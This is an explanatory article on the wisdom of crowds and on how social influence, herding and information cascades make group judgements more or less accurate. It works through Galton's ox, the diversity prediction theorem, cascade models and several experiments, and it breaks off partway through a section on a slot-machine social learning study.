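# Social learning and herding in crowd judgement: when interaction makes crowds wise or mad

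## What makes a crowd accurate, and what changes when its members can see each other?

The wisdom of crowds is the tendency of a group's combined answer, such as its average guess or majority vote, to be closer to the truth than most of its members' individual answers. Researchers have found it in guessing games, forecasts and votes, mostly among people who answered separately. In ordinary life, people seldom judge separately. They hear what others think, see what others buy, and change their minds. This can make the group's answer worse or better, and much of the disagreement over which to expect depends on some simple arithmetic and on what people mean by an accurate crowd.

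### Galton's ox

Accounts of crowd accuracy usually start with a competition at the West of England Fat Stock and Poultry Exhibition in Plymouth, which the statistician Francis Galton wrote up in *Nature* in 1907. Visitors paid sixpence for a card and wrote down their guess of what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. Galton borrowed the cards, threw out 13 that were defective or illegible, and ranked the other 787. He took the middle guess, the median, as the crowd's estimate, and reported that it was 1,207 pounds and that the true weight was 1,198.

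Both figures are slightly off. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's worksheets and found that the median guess was 1,208 pounds and the ox weighed 1,197, so the crowd missed by 11 pounds, a little under 1 per cent. A correspondent named Hooker had asked *Nature* for the mean, which Galton calculated as 1,197 pounds. This was exactly the ox's weight, but Galton had miscopied the weight and seems never to have noticed the match. The individual guesses were much less accurate, with a quarter at 1,162 pounds or less and a quarter at 1,236 or more.

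In the simplest sense, a crowd is wise when its combined judgement is closer to the truth than most members' own judgements. This standard is relative, so a crowd can meet it without being close to the truth. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, also use a relative standard, under which the crowd's expected squared error must be no larger than that of a member picked at random. When they reanalysed a sports-betting experiment, they found that the crowd passed this test even though it was biased and not especially accurate. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, call a crowd wise only if its combined answer is close to the truth while the separate answers lie far apart. Galton's crowd meets both kinds of standard. Many others meet only the relative one, which is easy to meet if the median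 represents the crowd. As *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) points out, the guesses on the far side of the median from the truth are all further off than the median, and they already make up half the total.

### Why the average beats the average member

The mean has a guarantee of its own. The social scientist Scott Page calls it the diversity prediction theorem, and it connects three quantities. Collective error is the squared distance between the group's mean and the truth. Average individual error is the mean of the members' own squared distances from the truth. Diversity is the mean squared distance of the guesses from their own average, in other words their variance. Then

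collective error = average individual error − diversity.

The proof starts by writing each person's error as the gap between their guess and the group mean, plus the gap between the group mean and the truth. When this sum is squared and averaged over everyone, the cross term vanishes because gaps from a mean add up to zero. This leaves diversity plus collective error.

Suppose the truth is 100 and four people guess 70, 90, 120 and 140. Their mean is 105, so the crowd's squared error is 25. The individual squared errors are 900, 100, 400 and 1,600, which average 750. The guesses' diversity, which is their average squared distance from the mean, is 725. Subtracting this diversity from the average individual error gives the crowd's error, 750 − 725 = 25. Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, did the same calculation for seven experts' predictions of the 2005 draft of American football players.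 Their average error was 137.3 and their diversity was 102.9, so the crowd's error was 34.4, compared with 75 for the best single expert.

Diversity can never be negative, so the mean's squared error can never exceed the average individual squared error. But the mean can easily do worse than most individuals. If the truth is 100 and five people say 98, 99, 101, 102 and 200, the mean is 120. Its squared error of 400 is far below the average of 2,002, yet four of the five people are closer to the truth. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, analysed almost 10,000 sets of predictions from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's survey of professional economists. The mean beat most of the economists in under 70 per cent of cases and all of them in under 2 per cent.

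Page concludes from the theorem that diversity matters just as much as individual ability. This is true of the equation but makes poor advice, because nobody can raise one term without changing the other. People whose guesses lie further apart usually have larger errors too. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) gives an example in which diversity more than triples, from 0.04 to 0.14, and the crowd's squared error grows more than fortyfold. Reia and Fontanari found that wider disagreement in the economists' forecasts went with larger collective error, as one would expect if hard questions both spread people's guesses and mislead them.

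The same caution applies in reverse when people talk and their guesses converge. We can see this by moving each of the four guesses halfway towards a shared point and comparing the results for different points.

| What the four people do | Guesses | Mean | Average individual error | Diversity | Collective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 70, 90, 120, 140 | 105 | 750 | 725 | 25 |
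| Move halfway to the group mean | 87.5, 97.5, 112.5, 122.5 | 105 | 206.25 | 181.25 | 25 |
| Move halfway to the person who said 140 | 105, 115, 130, 140 | 122.5 | 687.5 | 181.25 | 506.25 |
| Move halfway to the person who said 90 | 80, 90, 105, 115 | 97.5 | 187.5 | 181.25 | 6.25 |

Three quarters of the diversity disappears in each of the last three rows. The crowd's error stays the same in one of them, grows twentyfold in another and falls by three quarters in the last. Losing diversity therefore doesn't by itself make a crowd less accurate. The effect on accuracy depends on whether influence moves the average, and in which direction.

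Interaction can make individuals more accurate even when it makes the crowd less accurate. In the row where everyone drifts towards 140, the crowd's answer ends up badly wrong, but the average individual error falls slightly, from 750 to 687.5. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, give the general rule that the change in average individual error equals the change in collective error plus the change in diversity. They checked it against 2,236 trials from six published experiments. Diversity fell in 90 per cent of the trials, and under most forms of communication people who revised their answers were more likely to improve than to get worse, even in groups whose collective answer had deteriorated. Pilgrim and Becker think this explains some of the conflict in the literature, since studies of advice tend to measure individuals and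 studies of networks tend to measure groups.

### Errors that averaging cancels, and errors it keeps

The standard explanation of why a crowd's first average should be accurate assumes that people's errors are uncorrelated (or, better still, negatively correlated) and that people have no bias in common. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) sets out both assumptions.

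Take correlation first. Suppose each guess is off by a random amount with standard deviation s, and any two people's errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the mean of n guesses is then

s²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

The variance of the mean is the sum of the n individual variances of s² and the n(n − 1) covariances of ρs², divided by n². With s = 20 and a hundred independent people, the variance is 4, so the mean is typically off by 2. Raising ρ to just 0.2 increases the variance to 83.2 and the typical error to about 9. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because only the second term in the bracket shrinks as n grows. With a million people, the mean would still typically be off by 8.9.

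Another measure of the damage is the number of independent people to which a correlated crowd is equivalent. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the formula n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ], which makes the hundred guessers equivalent to a little under five. Arbuzov also describes a panel of twelve evaluators whose training is so similar that their biases correlate at 0.9. Together they remove those biases about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would. The purely random part of their joint score, however, falls to 0.29 of one person's, so the score looks much steadier than it should. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already found that the limits on what dependent sources can contribute tend to be very low.

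Seeing each other makes people's answers correlated, but the table shows that it doesn't always make them less accurate. If the hundred independent guessers all adopt their common mean, their answers become perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), but each person's typical error drops from 20 to 2, and the formula again gives 2 for the crowd. Correlation reduces accuracy when it comes from many people relying on the same few sources, such as newspapers, teachers or one loud member of the group.

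Shared bias is the part of the error that goes in the same direction for everyone, so averaging does not reduce it. Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, asked students in São Paulo to estimate three quantities without conferring. The mean guess was 22.0 centimetres for a paper strip that measured 22.4, 531 for a jar of 636 candies, and 561 for a book of 784 pages. Each mean was more accurate than most of the individual guesses, but the mean for the book was still 28 per cent too low.

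With a bias of that size, adding people makes the crowd's mean more reliably wrong. Nobre and Fontanari drew random groups of different sizes from the candy guesses and counted how often each group's mean came within 5 per cent of the truth. Groups of five did best, coming that close 14 per cent of the time, while groups of twenty or more did worse than a single guess picked at random. With the paper strip, where bias was small, accuracy kept improving as groups got larger.

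Interaction can also make a shared bias harder to correct. *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026) found that people performed worse in all three experimental conditions when their group's first answers leaned in the same direction. People in these groups also gave more weight to their peers.

### Mean, median or geometric mean

When people guess a large quantity, typically most guesses are low and a few are enormous. A count cannot fall below zero, but it has no upper limit. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) explain in *Crowd control* that people also tend to think about large numbers in orders of magnitude, so their guesses are wrong by multiples. If the true number is 1,000, someone who guesses too low by a factor of ten says 100, and someone who guesses too high by the same factor says 10,000. These two errors are the same size on a logarithmic scale,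 but on an ordinary scale the second is ten times the first, and the distribution has a long tail to the right.

A long tail of high guesses pulls up the arithmetic mean. For guesses of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the mean is 3,700, while the median is 1,000. The geometric mean, found by averaging the logarithms and converting back, is also 1,000. Lorenz and colleagues saw the same effect when they asked 144 students in Zurich about Swiss geography and crime. Switzerland's population density was 184 people per square kilometre. Before the students saw anyone else's answers, their guesses had an arithmetic mean of 2,644, a geometric mean of 132 and a median of 130. Whether those students were a wise crowd depends on how their guesses are averaged. Over all six questions, the arithmetic mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess in only 21.3 per cent of cases, but on the logarithmic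 scale the figure was 77.1 per cent.

Neither alternative removes bias. Across dozens of questions, Jayles and colleagues found that the median of the log guesses was about 0.9 times the log of the truth. For a true value of one million, that means a median guess of roughly 250,000.

Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, on the whole favour the median. A few absurd entries cannot move it, and with an odd number of people it is the only value that one majority considers not too high and another considers not too low. It also requires only that the answers can be ordered, whereas an average depends on whether the scale is linear or logarithmic. However, the median has no equivalent of Page's guarantee. If the truth is 100 and three people say 0, 0 and 100, the median, 0, has a larger error than the average member. At Plymouth, where the guesses had a longer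 tail on the low side, the mean rather than the median matched the weight exactly.

The choice of average also affects what counts as harmless influence. Suppose the people who said 100, 1,000 and 10,000 each move halfway to their arithmetic mean of 3,700. The mean stays the same, as in the earlier example, but the median rises from 1,000 to 2,350 and the geometric mean from 1,000 to about 3,130. A researcher using the arithmetic mean would report that interaction changed nothing, while one using the median or geometric mean would report that it ruined a perfect estimate.

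### What people learn from one another, and in which tasks

Social information is anything a person learns about other people's answers, choices or results, from a single stranger's estimate to an hour-long argument. Social learning means using this information to form one's own answer. A social learning strategy is a rule for when to copy, whom to copy and how strongly. For example, Jayles and colleagues asked students to estimate a quantity, showed them between one and eleven estimates from their group, and let them answer again.

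Herding occurs when people's choices align because they copy one another, whether the option they choose is good or bad. Commuters who all put up umbrellas when it rains are not herding, because they are responding to the rain. An information cascade is a special case of herding in which each person has good reason to ignore their own evidence and follow those who chose before. Pilgrim and Becker use "herding" more narrowly, for the tendency of members with average opinions to have the most influence.

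Experimenters have studied this with three sorts of task, and results from one may not hold for another. In a single-choice task, each person picks one option once, often after seeing what earlier people picked, and the crowd's answer is the majority choice. Condorcet's jury theorem is the counterpart here of Galton's average. If 101 people decide independently and each is right with probability 0.6, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, and if each is right with probability 0.4, the majority is wrong just as often. Observers see which option a person picked but learn little about how sure that person was.

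In repeated choice with rewards, people choose among the same options many times, much like picking a restaurant every week. They receive a payoff each time and may see what others are choosing. They keep getting new evidence, but only about options that somebody still tries, and the best option may change over time.

In numerical estimation, people give a number, see other people's numbers or a summary of them, and revise their own. Unlike a choice between two options, a numerical estimate shows how far apart two people are and lets one move part of the way towards the other.

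## How can people who reason well still copy a mistake?

When people choose in turn, later choosers can see what earlier ones picked but not how good their reasons were. Two papers from 1992 showed how this can produce information cascades that lead a whole population of careful reasoners to the wrong option. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) modelled people who each have some private evidence (a "signal") and see every earlier choice, but none of the signals behind them. Banerjee (1992) independently reached much the same result in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*.

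### Three farmers and a new seed

Suppose the farmers in a village decide, one after another, whether to plant a new seed. It is either better or worse than the old one, and both are equally likely at the start. Each farmer first tries a handful in the garden, and this trial gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time. Farmers can see what earlier farmers chose but not the results of their trials, and no harvest comes in until everyone has chosen.

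Ada chooses first. Her own trial is her only evidence, so she follows it, and anyone watching can work out from her choice what the trial showed.

Ben chooses next. Suppose Ada planted the new seed. If Ben's trial also went well, he plants it too. If it went badly, the two trials cancel out, leaving him at even odds, so he tosses a coin.

Cleo chooses next. If Ada and Ben chose differently, their evidence cancels out and, like Ada, she has only her own trial to follow. If both planted, she knows that Ada's trial went well and that Ben's probably did, though he may have tossed a coin. Even if her own trial goes badly, the odds still favour the new seed by about 57 to 43, so she plants regardless of her own result. If both refused, she refuses for the same reason.

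The cascade starts here, because Cleo's choice reveals nothing about her trial. The next farmer, Dan, knows only what she knew from Ada and Ben, plus the result of his own trial. He makes the same choice she did, and so does everyone after him. Even if they all reason correctly and don't care about fitting in, a thousand farmers may end up planting the new seed because of one garden trial and a second farmer's choice that may have been a coin toss.

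### Why watching others adds so little

The chance that the village ends up wrong follows from what Ada and Ben do. Suppose the new seed really is better, and write p for the chance that a trial is right. Ada plants with probability p. Ben then plants too if his trial is right, or if it is wrong and the coin tells him to, which has probability (1 + p)/2. Both therefore plant with probability p(p + 1)/2. They split with probability p(1 − p), and in that case the process starts afresh with Cleo. Since a restart changes nothing, the chance that the eventual cascade is correct is the chance that both plant, divided by the chance that they agree:

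[p(p + 1)/2] / (1 − p + p²).

With p = 0.7, Ada and Ben are both right 59.5 per cent of the time, both wrong 19.5 per cent of the time, and disagree the other 21 per cent. The cascade is therefore right with probability 0.595/0.79, or about 75 per cent, and wrong about 25 per cent of the time. It also starts quickly, with only about a 1 in 2,400 chance that ten farmers choose without starting one.

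A farmer who ignored the neighbours would be right 70 per cent of the time, so watching them adds only five percentage points. Together, the farmers' choices contain far more information when each is made separately. If 101 farmers each followed their own trial, the majority would be wrong about once in 77,000 times. Even with only three such farmers, the majority would be right 78 per cent of the time, which is more often than in a cascade of any size.

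| Private signal is right | Late chooser in a cascade is right | Majority of 101 separate choosers is right |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51.3% | 58% |
| 60% | 63.2% | 98% |
| 70% | 75.3% | over 99.99% |
| 90% | 94.0% | over 99.99% |

People who reason well can still copy a mistake because they stop using their own evidence sooner than is best for those who choose after them. Once the public record of choices outweighs a single private signal, the next person ignores their own signal and the record stops improving. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, compares the gain from seeing earlier choices with the gain from seeing all the earlier signals, which would eventually make everyone right. Seeing only choices gives less than half of the possible gain, however good the signals are, and about 18 per cent in the village.

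Banerjee calls the harm that each follower does to later people the "herd externality", and illustrates it with two restaurants. Everyone starts out thinking there is a 51 per cent chance that restaurant A is the better one. Of 100 people, 99 have signals favouring B, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A. For the second person the two signals cancel, so they go to A because of the slight initial lean towards it. They would have gone to A whatever their own signal was, so the third person learns nothing from their choice and does the same, and all 100 end up at A. If the second person had followed their own signal, the third would have gone to B, and so would everyone after that.

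One remedy, then, is to keep the first few people from seeing each other's choices. Their signals then reach everyone who comes later. Banerjee shows that people might all agree to this rule before knowing their place in the queue, even though those at the front would lose by it.

### Why a small piece of news can break a cascade

The farmers in a cascade know that it rests on little evidence. Suppose a thousand of them have planted the new seed, and then the agricultural office publishes a single trial, no more reliable than a farmer's, in which the seed did badly. The next farmer whose own trial also went badly now has reason to refuse the seed, so choices depend on private evidence again and the cascade is over. With the numbers used here, an official trial that was right only 57 per cent of the time would have been enough to end it, even if a million farmers had already planted.

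Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch contrast cascades with other causes of conformity. If people follow the crowd because it punishes deviants, or because a product is more useful when others have it, each new follower makes the pattern harder to change. New followers don't have this effect in a cascade, so a wrong cascade need not last. When signals are right 75 per cent of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that cascades are correct 81 per cent of the time without any public news. After a thousand people, this rises to 86 per cent if there is an average of one public signal per thousand people, and to 98 per cent if there are ten.

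Even a suspicion that the right answer has changed can be enough to make a crowd reverse its behaviour. In an example from the 2021 survey, there is a 10 per cent chance after the hundredth person that the right answer is redrawn, and so a 5 per cent chance that it is now different. The next person goes back to relying on their own signal, and the crowd reverses its behaviour more than 9 per cent of the time, nearly twice as often as the right answer changes.

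Real cases are harder to interpret. The 1992 paper cites a New Mexico village where 60 per cent of 84 growers had adopted a high-yielding hybrid corn by 1947, two years after its introduction. By 1949 only 3 per cent still grew it. This looks like a cascade that formed and broke, but by then the villagers had also eaten the corn and decided that it tasted worse, and the model leaves out that kind of personal experience.

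### Which assumptions carry the result

The farmers can only plant or refuse, so each choice reveals little of what the farmer believes. If each could plant any fraction of a field, and the best fraction rose smoothly with their confidence, others could infer the result of each farmer's trial from the fraction planted, and no cascade could start. This is one reason to expect numerical estimates to behave differently from votes.

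But adding a few more options may not help. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider people who must pick a number when the truth is either 0 or 1, and who lose the square of their distance from the truth. Suppose that signals are right 70 per cent of the time and people can pick only 0, ½ or 1. The first person picks ½ whatever the signal, because this has an expected loss of 0.25, compared with 0.3 for following the signal. Everybody else does the same, and nobody learns anything. Five evenly spaced options reduce the typical long-run error from 0.5 to below 0.2. When signals are right only 51 per cent of the time, though, 49 options do no better than three. Banerjee's formal model produces cascades even with a continuous line of options, because only one point on the line is rewarded. People therefore copy a predecessor exactly instead of moving a little towards their own evidence.

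Another assumption is that signals are bounded, which means there is a limit to how convincing any one person's evidence can be. Suppose nobody's evidence can shift the odds by more than 3 to 1. Once earlier choices favour planting by more than that, no private signal can overturn them. Smith and Sørensen (1996), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, proved that a population can settle permanently on the wrong option if, and only if, signals are bounded. If there is always some small chance that the next person has overwhelming evidence, somebody will eventually break a wrong herd. That break is informative to others because only strong evidence could have justified it.

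A correct herd can take a very long time to start. Smith and Sørensen held in 1996 that the average wait is infinite. Later work described in the 2021 survey found that it can be finite or infinite, depending on how often very strong signals occur. The survey also points out that no data could distinguish extremely rare strong signals from none at all, so unbounded signals are less reassuring in practice than in the theorem. Smith and Sørensen also distinguished herds from cascades. In some versions of the model, everyone ends up acting alike even though each person would still have acted differently given strong enough evidence, which none of them happened to have.

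The farmers also all want the same thing. The published version of the paper, by Smith and Sørensen (2000), lets people have different tastes, which can lead to another outcome, "confounded learning". Beliefs can get stuck at a point where the overall mix of choices would look the same whichever option was better. People still choose partly on their own evidence, and both options stay in use, but someone who watched their choices forever would learn nothing more about which option is better.

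Finally, the farmers choose in a fixed order that everyone knows, although in the simple model a running count of planters minus refusers is as useful as the full history. The order matters a great deal when some people are better informed than others. If Ada's trials were right 71 per cent of the time and everyone else's 70 per cent, Ben would defer to her whenever they disagreed. The whole village would follow her, and would be right 71 per cent of the time instead of 75. If people can decide when to choose, the best-informed person may well go first, because she has the least to gain from waiting. Some courts reverse this order. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, voted from most junior to most senior, so the juniors had to commit themselves before hearing from the most respected members.

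### Do people behave like this in the laboratory?

The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran the first well-known test, in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They chose at random between an urn with two light balls and one dark ball and an urn with two dark balls and one light ball. Participants took turns to draw a ball in private, put it back and announce which urn they thought it came from, and they earned money if they were right. A ball pointed to the right urn two times out of three. In 56 rounds, the early announcements leaned far enough one way that a later participant would do best to follow them. Cascades formed in 41 of these rounds, some of them on the wrong urn. Hung and Plott replicated the experiment in *Information Cascades* (2001) and again saw substantial cascades in an added version that rewarded people for conforming.

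People can reason their way into a cascade, but they do it less readily than the theory predicts. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments and estimated when following others would have been the better choice. In those situations, most people stuck to their own signal. On average, they abandoned it only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although switching is the better choice once the odds exceed 1 to 1.

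Some of this apparent stubbornness came from the method. Weizsäcker calculated the payoffs from the signals that appeared in the data, while the participants knew only the odds the experimenters had announced. A rational participant could therefore look biased when the two differed by chance. In a comment on the paper, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) redid the analysis with the announced odds and nearly the same data, 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. They found that when following others was the better choice, people did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent in Weizsäcker's analysis, and earned 87 per cent of what the best choice would have brought. When their own signal was the better guide, they followed it 92 per cent of the time. People were as likely as not to abandon their own signal when the chance that it was wrong reached 61 per cent, compared with 68 per cent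 in Weizsäcker's analysis.

The bias is therefore smaller than it first seemed, but it remains. *Social Influences in Sequential Decision Making* (Schöbel, Rieskamp and Huber, 2016) also found it by modelling how much weight people in a cascade experiment gave to private and social information.

Trusting one's own signal too much is a mistake for the individual, but it can help everyone else. When Cleo's trial contradicted Ada and Ben, she had a 57 per cent chance of being right if she followed them. This is below both estimates of the tipping point, so a typical participant in her place would have trusted her own trial and passed its result on to Dan. Bikhchandani and colleagues make a similar point about overconfidence. If every farmer whose evidence was evenly balanced followed their own trial instead of tossing a coin, two matching choices would always mean two matching trials. The village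 would then end up right about 84 per cent of the time instead of 75.

### Voting in turn and voting twice

Urn experiments suit the theory because the experimenter controls the signals. The sociologists Vincenz Frey and Arnout van de Rijt used ordinary questions instead, in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* (2020). Their laboratory participants answered 30 two-choice questions, such as which of two shapes has the larger area, or whether the French Revolution started in 1776 or 1789. They answered one after another. In one condition they saw how many earlier participants had chosen each answer, and in the other they saw no earlier answers.

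The main analysis covers the 25 questions that most people got right on their own. Over eight sessions, the majority was correct in 179 of 200 cases when group members couldn't see earlier answers and in 160 when they could, according to session counts in Frey and van de Rijt's appendix. The groups that couldn't see earlier answers did better in seven sessions and tied in the other.

Individual votes became more accurate with social information, even though majority decisions became less accurate. The same can happen with numerical guesses, but with votes it happens because the mistakes are concentrated in some groups. After a cascade, almost everyone is wrong in a quarter of villages. If people chose separately, the mistakes would be spread across villages, and the majority would be right in nearly all of them.

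Frey and van de Rijt then ran the experiment online with groups of 15 and 100, to see whether longer queues would correct early mistakes. Longer queues eventually did on easy questions, but on difficult ones wrong majorities sustained themselves and showed no tendency to correct. The vote count also influenced people more as it grew. These results fit the model in the appendix, in which weak influence leaves only one stable outcome, with most people right, while strong influence adds a second, with most people wrong. If 40 per cent of people would get a question wrong on their own, then at the average strength of influence that Frey and van de Rijt assumed in their simulations, a group can settle with only 19 per cent of its members right.

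Influence had a different effect on questions that most people get wrong. When people in groups of 100 voted separately on these questions, the majority was correct only 9 per cent of the time. When people could see earlier votes, the figure rose to 30 per cent, presumably because a few early voters sometimes happened to be right and others followed them. The laboratory groups showed a similar but less certain gain, from 35 to 57.5 per cent, and the groups of 15 showed none. Frey and van de Rijt designed the experiments for the easier questions, so the evidence on the harder ones is more limited.

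Other experiments had found that seeing votes made majorities more accurate. Frey and van de Rijt point out that people in those experiments voted independently before seeing one another's votes and revising their own. Their own experiments did not include this procedure, so the comparison is between separate studies. The theory explains why voting independently first should matter. If 101 farmers each write down a choice before seeing anyone else's, the tally reflects all 101 trials. The majority then favours the right seed in all but about one village in 77,000, so farmers who switch to the majority choice have good reason to. If the farmers choose in turn, the tally may reflect only two trials, however many farmers it counts. *Social Influence Strengthens Crowd Wisdom Under Voting* (2018), a simulation study, also found that influence can help. It argued that researchers had worried about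 the effect of influence on numerical estimates and neglected its effect on votes.

### Hit songs and false votes

Two larger experiments tested the question on working websites. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight separate "worlds" and also showed them how often people in their world had downloaded each song. Every world started with its download counts at zero.

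The songs' rankings differed a good deal from world to world, which suggests that success didn't depend only on the songs. A song called "Lockdown" came 26th among people who saw no download counts, first in one of the worlds, and 40th in another. The best-liked songs rarely did badly and the least-liked rarely did well, but luck could make a large difference to the rest. When the researchers made the counts more prominent by listing the songs in order of downloads, success became more unequal and harder to predict.

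Bikhchandani and colleagues treat this as evidence for the path dependence that their theory predicts, since a few early choices seem to have determined much of what followed. It isn't a pure test of cascades, because people could listen to a song before they downloaded it. They may have used the counts only to choose which songs to try, then judged those songs for themselves.

We also cannot tell from the experiment whether copying made the crowds less accurate. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by how often people downloaded it when they saw no download counts. This shows what people like when they choose alone, but there is no further fact about which song was best. A world that put "Lockdown" first had unusual tastes or luck, but it hadn't made an error the way a village with the wrong seed has.

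In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor used false votes to isolate the effect of an early opinion. Over five months, they randomly gave an up vote, a down vote or no vote to each of 101,281 new comments on a news website where users vote on each other's comments. The first person to see a comment with a false up vote was 32 per cent more likely to vote it up, and its final score was on average 25 per cent higher than that of an untouched comment. False down votes had no lasting effect on scores because other users corrected them. The simple cascade model does not predict this difference, since it treats adopting and rejecting alike.

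Because the researchers chose the votes at random, a vote contained no information about the comment. Two equally good comments could therefore end up with different scores because of who voted first. The music market was unpredictable in the same way, but here the researchers controlled the single cause. Accuracy again can't be measured, since nobody knows what score a comment deserves. The untouched comments don't provide a benchmark either, because their voters could also see earlier votes. Their scores reflect how the site's users normally influence one another, not what the same people would have thought on their own.

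## When does copying make a group better, and when does it trap it?

The farmers in the cascade model choose once, before any harvest. If they chose again every year, after each harvest, they would probably not stick with a bad early choice for long, because somebody would notice how badly it turned out. But the best option can change, and a group that found the old one quickly by copying may be slow to find the new one. Toyokawa, Whalen and Laland (2019), in *Social learning strategies regulate the wisdom and madness of interactive crowds*, studied both possibilities with an online game. They also fitted a model to the players' choices to estimate separately how much people copy and how strongly their copying favours the majority.

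### Three slot machines

In each of the game's 70 rounds, players picked one of three slot machines and won a few US cents, an amount that varied randomly around that machine's average. For the first 40 rounds, one machine was good and the other two were poor. At round 41, one of the poor machines became excellent, with a higher average than the good one. Players didn't know whether or when anything would change.

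People in a group played the same machines at the same time. Before each choice, they could see how many members had picked each machine in the previous round, but not how much anyone else had won.

The good machine kept paying as before, so players who stayed with it saw nothing wrong in their own winnings. They could discover the excellent machine only by trying it or by noticing that others had moved. In the cascade model, a small piece of public news can make everyone think again, but in this game no news arrives unless somebody looks for it. Maladaptive herding (herding that keeps a group on a wrong or outdated option) therefore has a good chance of appearing.

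Toyokawa and colleagues varied the difficulty by changing the gap between the machines' average payoffs. At low uncertainty the gap was 1.264 cents and the payoffs of better and worse machines barely overlapped, so a few tries were enough to tell them apart. The gap was 0.742 cents at moderate uncertainty and 0.3 cents at high uncertainty, where the payoffs overlapped considerably. Being trapped cost players least in the hardest version of the game. A player who missed the change altogether would have lost about 9 cents over the last 30 rounds at high uncertainty, compared with 22 cents at moderate and 38 cents at low.

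The researchers recruited 755 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They fitted their model to the 699 who stayed for at least 30 rounds, of whom 573 played in groups and 126 played alone. Of these 699 players, 113 were in the low-uncertainty game, 132 in the moderate and 454 in the high. The high-uncertainty game had the most players because the researchers expected that groups would need to be larger to produce collective wisdom when payoffs were so noisy.

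### How the model combines copying and experience

In the model, the probability that a player picks a particular machine is a weighted average of two influences:

probability of choosing a machine = σ × social influence + (1 − σ) × own learning.

The social learning weight, σ, is the share of a player's choice that depends on what others chose. The rest depends on the player's own winnings, so a player with σ = 0 ignores the group.

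Social influence depends on how many other people chose each machine in the previous round. Writing F₁, F₂ and F₃ for these numbers, the social influence of machine 1 is

(F₁ + 0.1)^θ / [(F₁ + 0.1)^θ + (F₂ + 0.1)^θ + (F₃ + 0.1)^θ].

The conformity exponent, θ, determines how strongly copying favours the popular machine. When θ is 1, each machine's influence is roughly proportional to the number of people on it. Above 1, the most popular machine gets more than its proportional share. At 0, each machine gets a third regardless of popularity, and a negative θ favours machines that few people chose. The 0.1 prevents division by zero when θ is negative and nobody has chosen a particular machine.

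Suppose you are in a group of ten, and the other nine players split 6, 2 and 1 across three machines. With θ = 1, the most popular machine's share of the social influence is 6.1/9.3, or about 66 per cent, close to the two thirds of the other players who chose it. With θ = 3, the three terms become 227, 9.3 and 1.3, so its share rises to about 96 per cent.

For own learning, the model gives each player a running estimate, Q, of what each machine pays. After the player wins r cents on a machine, the estimate for that machine becomes

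new Q = old Q + α(r − old Q).

The learning rate, α, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the latest result counts. With α = 0.5, an estimate of 2 cents rises to 2.5 after a win of 3 cents. Estimates for the other two machines stay the same, except in the first round, when the result determines all three. A player who gave up on a machine in round 5 will therefore have the same low estimate of it in round 50, even if it has since become the best.

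A standard formula called the softmax rule then turns the estimates into probabilities. The own-learning term for machine 1 is

exp(βQ₁) / [exp(βQ₁) + exp(βQ₂) + exp(βQ₃)],

where β measures how firmly the player sticks to whichever machine looks best. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is very large they always choose the machine with the highest estimate. The model lets both β and σ drift up or down during the game, because players may explore less or copy less as they gain experience.

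Suppose that Eve, one of the ten players, has just found out how well the new machine pays. She estimates that it pays 3.1 cents, compared with 2.4 for the old favourite and 1.6 for the poor machine. Of the other players, six are on the old favourite, two are on the poor machine and one is on the new machine. If β is 2 and Eve relies only on her own learning, she picks the new machine 77 per cent of the time. The table shows how copying changes this.

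| Social learning weight (σ) | Conformity exponent (θ) | Picks old favourite | Picks poor machine | Picks new best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 19% | 4% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 33% | 9% | 58% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 42% | 4% | 54% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 61% | 21% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 88% | 4% | 8% |

With σ = 0.3, Eve still picks the best machine more often than not. With σ = 0.9, her discovery hardly affects her choice, and if she also conforms strongly, she returns to the old favourite almost nine times out of ten.

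When σ is 0.3, the conformity exponent θ seems to matter little for Eve because she already knows about the new machine. It matters much more for players who don't. Suppose one of them sees eight people on the old favourite and only one on the new machine. With θ = 1, the new machine gets 12 per cent of the social influence, so at σ = 0.3 copying alone would lead this player to try it about once in 28 rounds. With θ = 3, it gets 0.25 per cent, and the player would try it about once in 1,300 rounds. Strong conformity thus stops the first few people who find a better option from drawing others to it.

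### Accuracy against flexibility

Toyokawa and colleagues first used the model to simulate groups of 3, 10 and 30 players at moderate uncertainty. They tried ten average values of σ and four of θ, and ran 10,000 groups for each combination. When θ averaged 1, large groups recovered from the change about as quickly as small ones.

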